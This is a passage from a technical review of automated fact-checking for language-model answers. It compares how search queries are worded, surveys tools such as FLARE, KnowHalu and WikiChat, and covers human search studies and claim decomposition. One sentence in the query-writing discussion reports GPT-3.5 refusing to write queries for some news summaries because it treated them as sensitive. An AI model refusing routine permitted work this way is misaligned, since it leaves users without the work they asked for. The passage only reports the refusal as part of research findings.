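One of Ai and colleagues' test sets has 85 claims that a certain atomic nucleus has an isomeric state, a long-lived excited form. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the top five abstracts for each claim, gave the right verdict on 13% and answered "uncertain" on 32%. Because only 8 of the claims are false, most of the other 55% must have been true claims that it marked as refuted. Without any search, the same model answered "uncertain" on 95%, so a shallow search combined with this rule produced more wrong verdicts than no search. Ai and colleagues' own system,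 ProClaim, searches repeatedly and keeps a record of the facts it finds. It was right on 52%, uncertain on 36% and wrong on the remaining 12%.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what each rule costs. Their judges compared 900 answers with short reference answers and did no searching. Writing *R* for the reference and *c* for a claim, they distinguish

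$$R\not\models c\quad\text{(unsupported)}\qquad\text{from}\qquad R\models\neg c\quad\text{(contradicted)}$$

A claim can meet the first condition without meeting the second, as a true detail does when the reference leaves it out.

When prompted to flag anything unsupported, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers a human annotator had found correct and missed 4 of the 401 hallucinated ones. When prompted to flag only contradictions and false specific claims, it flagged 76 correct answers and missed 47 hallucinated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, wrongly flagging 84 answers under the first prompt and 54 under the second, so the effect of the wording depends heavily on the model. The references in this test were only a few words long, which is an extreme case of missing evidence. A judge with ten search results would probably find fewer true details unsupported.

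The checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* has the most cautious rule. It accepts a "refuted" verdict only if the judge has marked at least one passage as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". This prevents a claim from being refuted only because evidence is missing, but such rules also overturn some correct verdicts.

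Keeping "refuted" and "not enough information" as separate labels seems the better default for a checker whose users see the verdicts. Anyone who wants VeriScore's measure can still add the two together, but if the checker merges them, users can't tell which claims were refuted.

### Invented people, papers and events

Requiring a refuting passage before a claim can be judged false works poorly for invented things, such as Sarah Collins's journey to Mars. Leaving the disputed detail out of the query may not help. The query "Who was the first person to travel to Mars?" has no correct answer, although it may find a page explaining that nobody has gone.

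Newspapers everywhere would have covered a journey to Mars, so *r* is close to 100%. If *r* is 99%, the probability formula gives a 96% chance that the claim is false after an empty search, on the same assumptions as before. A minor official in a small town might leave no trace online even if real, so an empty search is only weak evidence that the official doesn't exist.

Min and colleagues' rule suggests that it is better to check papers and court cases against a complete list. If a model cites an article in a named journal and year, the journal's contents pages for that year should list it, and a missing title refutes the claim. A court's own register can be used the same way to check a case number, but there is no such list for people in general. An ordinary web search can't establish that a paper or case doesn't exist, and it may also return a real paper with a similar title, which the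 judge may mistake for the invented one.

Expert sources occasionally record that something doesn't exist. The nuclear data table behind Ai and colleagues' 85 claims, for example, flags isomeric states that someone reported and others later disproved. It would not flag a state that a language model had just invented, because nobody had reported it.

### When nobody has published a refutation

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) argues that refuting passages are often missing for real misinformation too. One example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. If it were true, reliable outlets would probably report it. Since it isn't, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would spare sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to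 the false premise that the vaccines used squalene harvested from sharks.

Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes fact-checked 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that automated text-checking could not address, such as doctored images. For 49 of the remaining 75, the fact-checkers relied on knowing where the claim came from, such as a misread law or a satirical article. For 20 (27%), they had evidence that contradicted the claim regardless of its origin. They rejected 5 because no trusted evidence supported them, and relied on expert statements for the last one.

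An automated checker that searches with the text of a claim can realistically find only the kind of evidence used in those 20 cases. It can't easily find the claim's source from the wording, and Glockner and colleagues consider the problem circular. A source such as a satirical article or a misread law counts against the claim only if the checker has established that the claim came from it, and it can't establish that from the text alone.

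The 27% figure should not be applied to language models, though. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and may do harm, and such claims spread easily where reliable information is scarce. Many model errors concern facts that reference works state plainly. Glockner and colleagues contrast the shark claim with a FEVER claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, which any description of it as a Spanish-language network refutes. Naming the wrong composer for *Star Wars* is the same kind of error. Their argument applies more strongly when a model writes about recent events or obscure subjects.

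Tracing a claim to its source also helps less when a model hallucinated the claim, because there is usually no author whose reasoning a checker could examine. If the model cites a source, however, the checker can open it and see whether it supports the claim.

### People who search to check a claim

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with or without searching online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to true, while 5.8% of those who had believed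 it switched to false. The effect persisted when other participants judged the same articles three to six months after publication.

The fifth experiment recorded people's queries and their top ten Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. About 9% of the queries were the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this gap arose because the article itself appeared in some of the results, but when it was excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

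One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that contained the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues call this a data void, a topic or phrase for which search engines find little but unreliable material. As in the Peking search, a distinctive false detail led to the wrong pages. But here other sites had repeated the famine story and seemed to confirm it, whereas a newly hallucinated claim has not yet been repeated elsewhere.

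There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. People weren't assigned their queries at random, and those who pasted in headlines tended to have lower digital literacy and may have differed in other ways too. Searching also increased belief in true news, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, so part of the effect may be that finding any coverage of a story makes it more believable.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer et al., 2025) analyses 765 queries from that experiment about misleading articles. People who came to believe the article had used more words from its headline in their queries. Those who recognised it as misleading had made more queries (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and had seen slightly more reliable sources.

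A language model then wrote queries after reading the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full article. Average source reliability barely differed, at 94.6, 95.3 and 94.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. By then the articles were more than two years old, and much of the poor material had probably disappeared from the search results.

Finally, they tested whether advice would help by dividing 200 people into five groups and showing four of the groups a search tip. A tip to use one's own words made almost no difference to the reliability of the results (90.8, against 90.4 with no tip), and 55% of that group identified the article as false, compared with 60% of those without a tip. A tip to read all the results before writing a query looked more promising, with 78% identifying the article as false, but Elsweiler and colleagues neither planned nor ran a statistical test of that outcome.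 The link between headline words and belief is therefore still a correlation, and the experiment does not show that a tip can break it.

Searching can also reduce belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet. The average credibility rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 participants each rate the accuracy of nine answers from language models, some correct and some with minor or major hallucinations. One group saw no search results, another saw three fixed results from Google, and a third ran its own searches. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

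| Answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered trust in hallucinated answers, and people's own searches also raised trust in correct ones. The improvement was modest, and even with search results, the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

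The searches in this experiment started from the question the model had been asked, such as what happens if you swallow gum, and participants could edit the query before running it. About 91% of the results contained at least one correct answer. That may explain why searching helped here and misled people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, but the topics also differed. Nahar and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, many of which websites have already debunked, while Aslett and colleagues used news only a few days old in most of their experiments. Neither team had people check the same false statement with both kinds of query.

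## Queries that leave out the disputed detail

If a false detail pulls the search towards the wrong passages, the simplest remedy is to remove it from the query. For example, "Did Joe Biden attend the University of Pennsylvania?" becomes "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The answer is the University of Delaware, and the second query doesn't favour pages about Pennsylvania.

We can write a claim as *P*(*d*), where *d* is the disputed detail and *P* is the rest of the claim. In a specific query, we ask whether *P*(*d*) is true. In a general query, we ask which *x* make *P*(*x*) true, or enter *P* with a blank in place of *d*.

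A general query leaves out only one detail of a claim. The claim that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California has three details that could be wrong, so it has three general queries, one for each detail. "Who founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California?" leaves out the founder but keeps the year and the place. If the year is wrong, this query still contains the error.

The checker must choose which detail to remove before it has seen any evidence. FLARE removes the words to which the language model assigned a low probability. KnowHalu removes the detail the model gave as its answer to the user's question.

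### Removing the words the model was unsure of

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLARE, a method that searches while a model is still writing. It corrects the draft instead of giving verdicts. The model first drafts its next sentence without looking anything up. Each token in the draft (a word or part of one) has a probability, which measures how likely the model was to produce that token at that point. A low probability often means the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

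FLARE compares these probabilities with two thresholds. The first, θ, determines whether to search at all. If *ŝ* is the draft and *p*(*w*) the probability of a token *w*, then

$$\text{next sentence}=\begin{cases}\hat{s} & \text{if } p(w)\ge\theta \text{ for every token } w \text{ in } \hat{s}\\[2pt] \text{a rewrite using the search results} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second, β, determines what goes into the query. FLARE masks (deletes) every token with a probability below β and searches with the rest:

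$$q=\text{the tokens } w \text{ of } \hat{s} \text{ with } p(w)\ge\beta$$

Jiang and colleagues set θ to 0.8 and β to 0.4 in their tests on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each need two or more facts from Wikipedia. Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" and gives "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.9. FLARE searches because 0.3 is below θ, and it removes "Pennsylvania" from the query because 0.3 is also below β. If the probability were 0.6, FLARE would still search, but with the whole sentence, including the false university. Raising β above 0.6 would remove "Pennsylvania" in that case too, but it would also delete more correct words.

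FLARE can also write a question instead of deleting words. For each phrase whose token probabilities fall below β, it prompts GPT-3.5 to write a question that the phrase would answer. If there are several questions, it searches with each one and interleaves the results. With a keyword retriever such as BM25, which Jiang and colleagues used for Wikipedia, the two methods should give similar results, since both keep the doubtful words from affecting the score. A dense retriever trained on questions might work better with a question than with a sentence that has words missing.

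Leaving out the doubtful words helped a little. With the whole draft sentence as the query, 48.8% of FLARE's final answers on 2WikiMultihopQA exactly matched the reference answer. That share rose to 49.8% with the threshold β at 0.2 and 51.0% at 0.4, then fell to 50.6% at 0.6, perhaps because the higher threshold also removed useful words.

The test had 500 questions, so the gain from 48.8% to 51.0% is 11 questions. That gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if one version was right and the other wrong on at most 31 questions. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were.

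The two versions may also differ in how often they searched. The unmasked scores are identical, on all four measures, to those of another run in the paper that searched before every sentence, not only before doubtful ones. If it is the same run, some of the gain could come from searching less often. That effect is probably small, because accuracy on this dataset levelled off once FLARE searched for more than about 60% of sentences.

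Jiang and colleagues compared masking with question writing on two other datasets. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, exact match was 45.7% with masking and 46.2% with questions. On WikiAsp, where the model writes a summary of a topic from web pages, both methods scored 53.4 for factual consistency. So it seems to matter little which method removes the doubtful detail from the query.

A third version of FLARE prompted the model to write its own search terms just before it needed a fact. In one example from the prompt, the model is explaining the colours of Ghana's flag and searches for "Ghana flag red meaning" before it has said what red stands for. The query is general because the model hasn't generated that detail yet. But exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA was only 42.4%, because the model searched too rarely and wrote unreliable search terms.

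### KnowHalu's paired queries

KnowHalu checks finished answers. It uses the user's question to identify the disputed detail, which is the one the answer supplies. For each such detail, it writes a specific query and a general one, searches Wikipedia with both, and merges the results.

Zhang and colleagues include a worked example in their instructions to the model. The question asks who composed the score for the 1977 space film in which Luke Skywalker first appeared, and the answer to be checked is that Joy Williams composed the score for *Star Wars*. The steps are as follows:

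1. The extraction step looks for a composer in the answer and finds one, so the answer goes on to fact-checking.
2. The model works out what to verify first. The question never names the film, so the first pair of queries asks whether *Star Wars* is the film in question, and which film is. The evidence confirms *Star Wars*.
3. The second pair is "Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?" and "Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?" The retriever returns the top *k* passages for each.
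4. Another call to a language model condenses the passages. It writes the result either as ordinary sentences, which Zhang and colleagues call unstructured knowledge, or as triplets such as (John Williams, composed, "Star Wars" score), which they call structured.
5. The judge reads the queries and the condensed evidence, but not the passages themselves, and labels the answer "incorrect".

The full system runs the last steps once with sentences and once with triplets. If the preferred form gives an inconclusive or low-confidence verdict, the system can use the verdict from the other form.

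In this example, the condensed evidence also includes the triplet (Joy Williams, did not compose, "Star Wars" score). Neither retrieved passage mentions her, so the condensing model is supposed to infer this because someone else composed the score. That inference is sound only when the question has a single answer. If a film had two composers, a general query might return a passage naming only one of them, and a checker using this inference would wrongly reject an answer naming the other.

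Another example in the instructions may make the triplet version too cautious. It uses the true claim that William Styron wrote *Sophie's Choice*. One of the passages discusses Styron's position "in the writing of this novel", yet the sample answer is that no specific information is available. The sentence version has a different second passage, which doesn't mention Styron. In the tests below, the judge abstained more often with triplets than with sentences.

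### Which errors each kind of query prevents

Zhang and colleagues ran KnowHalu with specific queries only, general queries only, and both. They used Starling-7B, a model released in 2023, and set *k* to two. The test set had 1,000 questions from HaluEval, which pairs each question with one correct and one hallucinated answer. The table gives percentages of the hallucinated and of the correct answers. The judge was undecided about the rest.

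| Evidence | Queries | Hallucinated, caught | Hallucinated, accepted | Correct, accepted | Correct, flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets | Specific | 57.4 | 22.8 | 64.1 | 17.3 | 60.75 |
| Triplets | General | 65.6 | 18.9 | 58.7 | 22.4 | 62.15 |
| Triplets | Combined | 68.1 | 22.9 | 65.6 | 22.4 | 66.85 |
| Sentences | Specific | 66.0 | 22.5 | 64.9 | 24.4 | 65.45 |
| Sentences | General | 70.4 | 19.0 | 60.7 | 23.4 | 65.55 |
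| Sentences | Combined | 68.2 | 26.5 | 69.9 | 21.9 | 69.05 |

General queries caught more hallucinations than specific ones, by 8.2 points with triplets and 4.4 with sentences, but they also passed fewer correct answers, by 5.4 and 4.2 points respectively. We would expect this if false details harm the search and true ones help it.

The two effects nearly cancel out in the average only because half the answers in the test were hallucinated. If fewer were, the loss on correct answers would count for more. Based on these figures, general queries give higher overall accuracy with triplets only when more than about 40% of answers are false. With sentences, the threshold is about half. Most developers would still accept some loss of accuracy to catch more false claims, so they shouldn't choose on overall accuracy alone.

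Combined queries have the best average accuracy in both versions because the judge was undecided less often. With sentences, it abstained on 5.3% of hallucinated answers when given results from combined queries, compared with 11.5% for specific queries and 10.6% for general ones. When it did reach a decision, it was about equally reliable with every kind of query, and was right 74% to 76% of the time.

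Some of those extra decisions were the most harmful kind of error, accepting a hallucinated answer. With sentences as evidence, the checker accepted 26.5% of hallucinated answers when it used both queries and 19.0% when it used general queries alone. At least on these results, general queries alone are the better choice for a developer mainly concerned about false claims being marked as supported, even though combined queries are more accurate.

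### Two queries also bring twice the passages

With *k* at two, a single query gives the checker two passages, while a pair gives it up to four. The improvement from combining the queries could therefore come from having both kinds of query or just from having more to read.

Zhang and colleagues also varied *k* for the combined queries, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Queries | Passages per search step | Accuracy, triplets | Accuracy, sentences |
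|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, *k* = 2 | 2 | 60.75 | 65.45 |
| General, *k* = 2 | 2 | 62.15 | 65.55 |
| Combined, *k* = 1 | up to 2 | 62.70 | 65.20 |
| Combined, *k* = 2 | up to 4 | 66.85 | 69.05 |
| Combined, *k* = 5 | up to 10 | 65.75 | 69.80 |

The advantage of combining queries disappears when the number of passages is the same. Using one passage from each query scores 0.55 points higher than general queries alone with triplets and 0.35 points lower with sentences, but chance could easily produce either difference on a test of this size. The comparison puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, because its two queries sometimes return the same passage, which leaves the checker with only one.

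KnowHalu's results don't show that a checker needs both queries, because they don't include a test of a single query with four passages. If general queries with *k* at four also reached about 67% and 69%, the second query would be adding only more text. If they stayed near 62% and 66%, the two queries together would be finding evidence that neither finds alone. Going from four passages to ten brought almost no further gain, so more text doesn't help indefinitely.

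### How much of the difference comes from the search

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues works as a control, although they don't present it as one. HaluEval supplies a passage with the relevant facts for each question. In this experiment, KnowHalu generated its queries as before but always received the supplied passage, so the wording of the queries couldn't affect the retrieval.

| Evidence | Queries | Hallucinated, caught | Correct, accepted | Average accuracy |
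|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets | Specific | 60.7 | 86.6 | 73.65 |
| Triplets | General | 67.8 | 83.1 | 75.45 |
| Triplets | Combined | 65.8 | 84.5 | 75.15 |
| Sentences | Specific | 70.3 | 86.5 | 78.40 |
| Sentences | General | 72.4 | 85.9 | 79.15 |
| Sentences | Combined | 68.9 | 84.2 | 76.55 |

General queries still caught more hallucinations than specific ones here, which suggests that finding better passages isn't their only benefit. With triplets, their advantage was 7.1 points, only slightly less than the 8.2 points when KnowHalu searched Wikipedia. With sentences, it fell from 4.4 points to 2.1.

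Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the models process the evidence. Both the condensing model and the judge receive the query. If a passage is about John Williams and the query is "Did Joy Williams compose the score?", the condensing model has to detect a mismatch between two similar names, whereas with "Who composed the score?" it only has to copy the name. A specific query may also act as a leading question, making a small model more likely to answer "yes". These explanations are guesses, but the table shows that the two kinds of query can produce very different results even without any search.

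The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the supplied passages are much better than those from Wikipedia and the models make different mistakes with them. The difference between 8.2 and 7.1 therefore can't be treated as the effect of the search. Zhang and colleagues also report only verdicts in these tests. Counting how often each kind of query found a refuting passage would measure the effect on the search directly.

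Combining the queries didn't win here either. It was slightly worse than general queries alone with triplets, and 2.6 points worse with sentences.

### When specific queries do better

On news summaries, specific queries worked better than general ones. Zhang and colleagues tested KnowHalu on 500 pairs of summaries from HaluEval, each with one faithful and one hallucinated summary. For each query, the system read the top three passages of the summarized article. Average accuracy with specific queries was 62.6% with triplets and 64.6% with sentences, compared with 61.0% and 62.9% for general queries. Combined queries again did best, at 62.8% and 66.1%, though only slightly better than specific queries.

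With sentences as evidence, general queries caught 84.0% of the hallucinated summaries, compared with 67.6% for specific queries. But they passed only 41.8% of the faithful ones, compared with 61.6%.

The rules of this test probably account for much of that. The article is supposed to contain everything the summary says, so the judge can't answer "inconclusive", and a detail it can't find counts as a hallucination. The checker also splits each summary into short parts and flags the whole summary if any part fails. When a search misses the right passage, the checker will therefore flag the summary whether it is true or false. Reducing *k* from five passages per query to one had the same effect. With combined queries and sentences, it raised the share of hallucinated summaries caught from 58.8% to 76.2%, and lowered the share of faithful ones passed from 70.4% to 49.6%.

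When the search covers a single article, a false detail also has little text to match, and the true details in a specific query still help find the right sentence. The same should apply when a lawyer checks a memo against one contract.

A model can also fail to write the queries. GPT-3.5 refused to write any for some summaries because it treated the content as sensitive. For others, including one that recommended shaving cream for jellyfish stings, it found nothing to check. Zhang and colleagues report that such cases made up about 10% of the test set. Starling-7B wrote queries for the examples that GPT-3.5 had refused.

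### The comparison with WikiChat

KnowHalu also did much better than WikiChat, which searches Wikipedia with the claim itself. On the HaluEval questions, WikiChat averaged 49.1%, while KnowHalu averaged 72.05% with GPT-3.5. The general queries may not account for the whole gap of about 23 points.

The way Zhang and colleagues adapted WikiChat makes that unsafe. They gave it a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was "a result of hallucination", and let it fact-check its own reply rather than the answer directly. WikiChat therefore searched for claims about the answer, and some of them made no sense as Wikipedia searches.

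In the printed example, the question asks who directed the 2007 film with the actress Jin Ji-hee, and the answer to be checked is Kim Pil-sung. The first claim in WikiChat's draft reply was, correctly, that this answer is a result of hallucination. Searching Wikipedia for that claim returned the articles on chronic hallucinatory psychosis and tactile hallucination, and the verdict was "not enough information".

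The second claim was that there is no record of a 2007 film with Jin Ji-hee directed by Kim Pil-sung. The search contained the false name but still worked. Its top result was a passage about the 2007 film *Hansel and Gretel*, with Jin Ji-hee in the cast, from the article on its actual director, Yim Pil-sung. Under the simple word-weight model, a near error like "Kim" for "Yim" should do little harm. WikiChat then marked its own claim as refuted, perhaps because it confused the two names, and said in its final reply that it had found no relevant information.

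In the one example that Zhang and colleagues print, the false detail didn't divert either search. One search failed because of how they had put the question to WikiChat, and the other found the right passage, which the judge misread. The systems also differ in other ways, since KnowHalu has the extraction step, splits the question into stages and condenses the evidence, and WikiChat does none of these in the same form. The comparison therefore gives almost no information about the effect of the query.

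### Later tests

Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) repeated KnowHalu's evaluation with Starling-7B in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*. On the HaluEval questions, they measured 75.25% with triplets and 76.85% with sentences, close to the published 75.45% and 79.15%. On summaries, they measured 62.2% and 65.3%, compared with the published 62.8% and 66.1%.

On the questions, the replication matched the published figures for supplied passages, so this part probably involved no search. It also didn't compare general with specific queries. The results confirm that the checker performs as described when it has the right passage, but they don't show whether general queries find better passages.

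They also replaced the judge with HHEM, a small classifier that scores whether one text is consistent with another. Without KnowHalu's queries, HHEM reached 76.9% accuracy on the questions in ten minutes, while KnowHalu needed about eight hours for its queries and three for its judgments. Adding KnowHalu's extraction step to HHEM raised accuracy to 82.2%, but giving HHEM the evidence from KnowHalu's queries lowered it to 73.7%. Carefully written queries seem wasted on a checker that already has the relevant passage, so their value must come from the search.

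*JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested query writing with live Google searches. The researchers trained a model to extract claims from an answer and write a query for each, and a second model judged each claim from the top ten snippets. When they searched with the claims themselves and changed nothing else, the F1 score for hallucinations fell by 4.82 points. F1 combines the share of hallucinations the system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The test covered 1,000 questions and answers in English and Chinese.

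This is better evidence than KnowHalu's that query wording matters in a real search, since the number of snippets and the judge stayed the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the disputed detail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues selected training queries that were relevant, concise and natural enough for a search engine. A query that includes the detail, such as "Did Joy Williams compose the *Star Wars* score?", could meet all three criteria. The gain may come from shorter queries, from better phrasing, or partly from queries that happened to be general.

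### Errors the model is sure of

Removing low-probability words from the query only works if the model gave its mistake a low probability. If every token in a false sentence has a probability above θ, FLARE doesn't search at all. If a false name has a high probability but a true date next to it has a low one, FLARE searches with the name and without the date, which is worse than using the whole sentence.

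A model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is true. In *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of detecting hallucinations from token probabilities. On 300 HaluEval answers, half of them hallucinated, these methods were 51% to 56% accurate with Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would give 50%. Their detector, which uses a search engine and other tools, reached 74%.

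Those figures probably understate what FLARE can do. ChatGPT wrote the answers, so Qwen's probabilities measure how unlikely the text was under a different model. The methods also give each answer a single score, while FLARE looks for the lowest-probability words within a sentence. But Bao and colleagues are right that no method of this kind can catch a mistake the model makes with high confidence.

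Searching can make the probabilities even less informative. A model that copies a name from a search result gives it a high probability because the name is in its prompt, whether or not the source is reliable. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that such copying flattens the differences in confidence between a search agent's answers. Ignoring the copied words restored the differences but didn't make them useful again for telling good answers from bad ones. FLARE partly avoids this problem because it drafts each sentence after the first without the search results in its prompt. A checker that reads token probabilities from the finished answer of a model with web search doesn't avoid it.

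Some commercial models don't give developers access to the probabilities. *AB-RAG* (2026), a system that adapts how much it searches to each question, handles such models by asking for several answers and measuring how far they agree. A checker could use the same method to pick the disputed detail. If five answers agree that Biden went to university but name three different universities, the checker would leave the university's name out of the query. Like the probabilities, this method can miss a confident error, because the model may repeat it in all five answers.

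### Leaving out the wrong detail, or too much

KnowHalu depends on the question rather than on confidence. It works well on HaluEval because the answers there are short and the question shows which detail they supply. In a long answer, many claims don't respond to any particular question, so the checker has to guess which part is in doubt.

If the checker guesses wrong about which detail is disputed, the false detail stays in the query. Suppose the claim is that Christopher Nolan composed the *Star Wars* score. If the checker treats the film as the disputed detail, it will search for "Which film score did Christopher Nolan compose?" This query is phrased generally, but it still contains the name that made the specific query fail.

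*Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that corrects false claims by hiding parts of them and having a language model fill the gaps from retrieved evidence. The paper notes that the usual method, which hides names and noun phrases, sometimes hides irrelevant words. In a medical claim about pulmonary embolism and high blood oxygen levels, it might hide just "oxygen" or "indicated". Another method hides the words that don't appear in the evidence. That is sensible when correcting a claim, but it can't be used for a first search because no evidence has been retrieved yet.

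Santra and colleagues' method tries several candidate phrases, starting with the one most similar to the whole claim and then adding phrases unlike those already chosen. Covering different parts of the claim makes it more likely that the false phrase is among them, although similarity to the claim doesn't indicate that a phrase is false. A checker could do the same by writing one general query for each detail, but this would require a separate search for each. Their system hides details only when it rewrites the claim, and still retrieves evidence using the full claim, including the error.

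Removing every doubtful detail at once takes fewer searches, but it can make the query too broad. In the invented word weights for the Peking search, "Westphalia" accounts for 4 of the right passage's 6 points. If the checker removed that word as well as "Peking, China", only "peace" and "signed" would remain, and any article about the signing of a peace treaty would score as high as the right passage.

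Even a well-chosen general query loses information when the claim is true. In KnowHalu's Wikipedia tests with sentences as evidence, the judge was undecided on 15.9% of correct answers with general queries and 10.7% with specific ones. A question such as "What did the minister say in 2019?" matches thousands of passages, while the minister's exact words would match very few. Such a query needs enough surrounding details to identify the event, and any of those details could also be false.

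## Splitting a claim into parts and questions before searching

Another way to handle a claim with several doubtful details is claim decomposition, in which the checker splits an answer or a complex claim into smaller statements or questions and searches for each one separately. Suppose a model writes that Christopher Nolan composed the score for the 1977 film in which Luke Skywalker first appeared. This claim combines a detail about the film with one about its composer, and a checker can split it in several ways.

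| | The film | The composer |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Luke Skywalker first appeared in the 1977 film *Star Wars* | Christopher Nolan composed the *Star Wars* score |
| Yes/no questions | Did Luke Skywalker first appear in the 1977 film *Star Wars*? | Did Christopher Nolan compose the *Star Wars* score? |
| Open questions | In which 1977 film did Luke Skywalker first appear? | Who composed the *Star Wars* score? |

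After splitting, the checker can mark the film as supported and the composer as refuted, so the user learns where the error is. Splitting also turns a chain of facts into single steps. An article on the soundtrack may never mention Luke Skywalker, so a query that names the film is more likely to find that article. The checker has to identify the film before it can write that query, and KnowHalu does this with its first pair of queries.

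However, the statement and the yes/no question about the composer still contain the false name "Christopher Nolan" after the split, so they remain specific queries. Splitting can even make the query worse, because moving "1977" and "Luke Skywalker" into another query removes true details that could have helped find the refuting passage, while "Christopher Nolan" keeps its full weight. Naming the film makes up for part of this loss, but only the open question removes the false name.

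### Questions that take the error for granted

A verification question is one whose answer helps decide whether a claim is true. Open questions are more useful for searching, but they can contain false assumptions. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which assumes that such a film exists and that there were Oscars that year, although the first ceremony was in 1929.

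Their remedy is to have a model rewrite each question as a series of questions. The first is whether there was an Oscar in 1928, the second is whether a Bollywood film won it, and the last is which film won. They tested a checker with three prompts and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. On BioNLI, a set of biomedical claims, adding ordinary questions raised balanced accuracy from 72.3–77.6% to 76.6–78.0%, depending on the prompt. Removing the assumptions from those questions added at most one more point. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, removing the assumptions lowered balanced accuracy with two of the three prompts, by 0.3 and 1.8 points.

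Roy Dipta and Ferraro supplied the evidence, so these figures measure how well the judge reasons, not how well the questions retrieve evidence. The model also had the evidence when it wrote its questions, which a checker wouldn't have before its first search. Rewriting can also hurt the search by putting the disputed detail back into the query, as in "Has any Bollywood movie won an Oscar?"

### Good questions are easier to write afterwards

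*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. People wrote an average of 2.6 verification questions for each claim. Most of the questions are open, and only 17% of the answers are a plain yes or no.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' baseline checker searched Google using only the claim's nouns, verbs and adjectives. It also searched with questions generated by BLOOM, a 2022 language model, which was given the annotators' questions for ten similar claims. When the researchers checked 20 claims by hand, the search results contained useful evidence for 9 of them. Searching with the annotators' own questions would have found the right evidence for 16.

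With only 20 claims, the underlying rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 26% to 66% for the automatic searches and from 58% to 92% for the annotators' questions. The comparison also favors the annotators, because they wrote their questions while finding the answers, could read the professional fact-check as they worked, and were told to reconstruct the fact-checker's reasoning.

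One claim in the dataset is that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. An annotator first asked about total emissions in 2007. The claim doesn't mention 2007, so a checker that had read only the claim would have little reason to pick that year. The 16 out of 20 is better read as a measure of how much useful evidence Google could return than as a target for automatic questions.

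Language models have become much better at writing questions since then. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition between 21 teams on an extended version of the dataset. Many of the top teams said that generating questions, rather than searching with the claim, was essential for finding evidence. This is the teams' judgment rather than an experimental result. The competition also favoured questions, because evidence scored higher when it resembled the annotators' questions and answers, and the organisers had used those questions as search queries to assemble the documents that most teams searched.

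*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) compares queries written with and without hindsight on a much larger scale, using claims about numbers and dates and 165,700 pieces of web evidence. Three methods split the claim without any other information. A fourth gave GPT-3.5 the fact-checker's published explanation and had it write the searches that the fact-checker might have made. A small classifier, RoBERTa, then judged the claims. The F1 scores in the table show how well it identified false claims and "conflicting" ones, which are often partly true and partly false.

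| Queries | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 100 | Verdict accuracy (%) | F1, false claims | F1, conflicting claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 0.32 | 0.51 | 66.53 | 81.46 | 31.02 |
| ClaimDecomp | 0.32 | 0.57 | 64.57 | 79.97 | 35.81 |
| ProgramFC | 0.31 | 0.52 | 65.67 | 81.19 | 37.15 |
| Small model trained on the hindsight queries | 0.31 | 0.56 | 66.25 | 81.39 | 36.95 |
| Written from the fact-checker's explanation | 0.54 | 0.82 | 66.45 | 80.78 | 50.25 |

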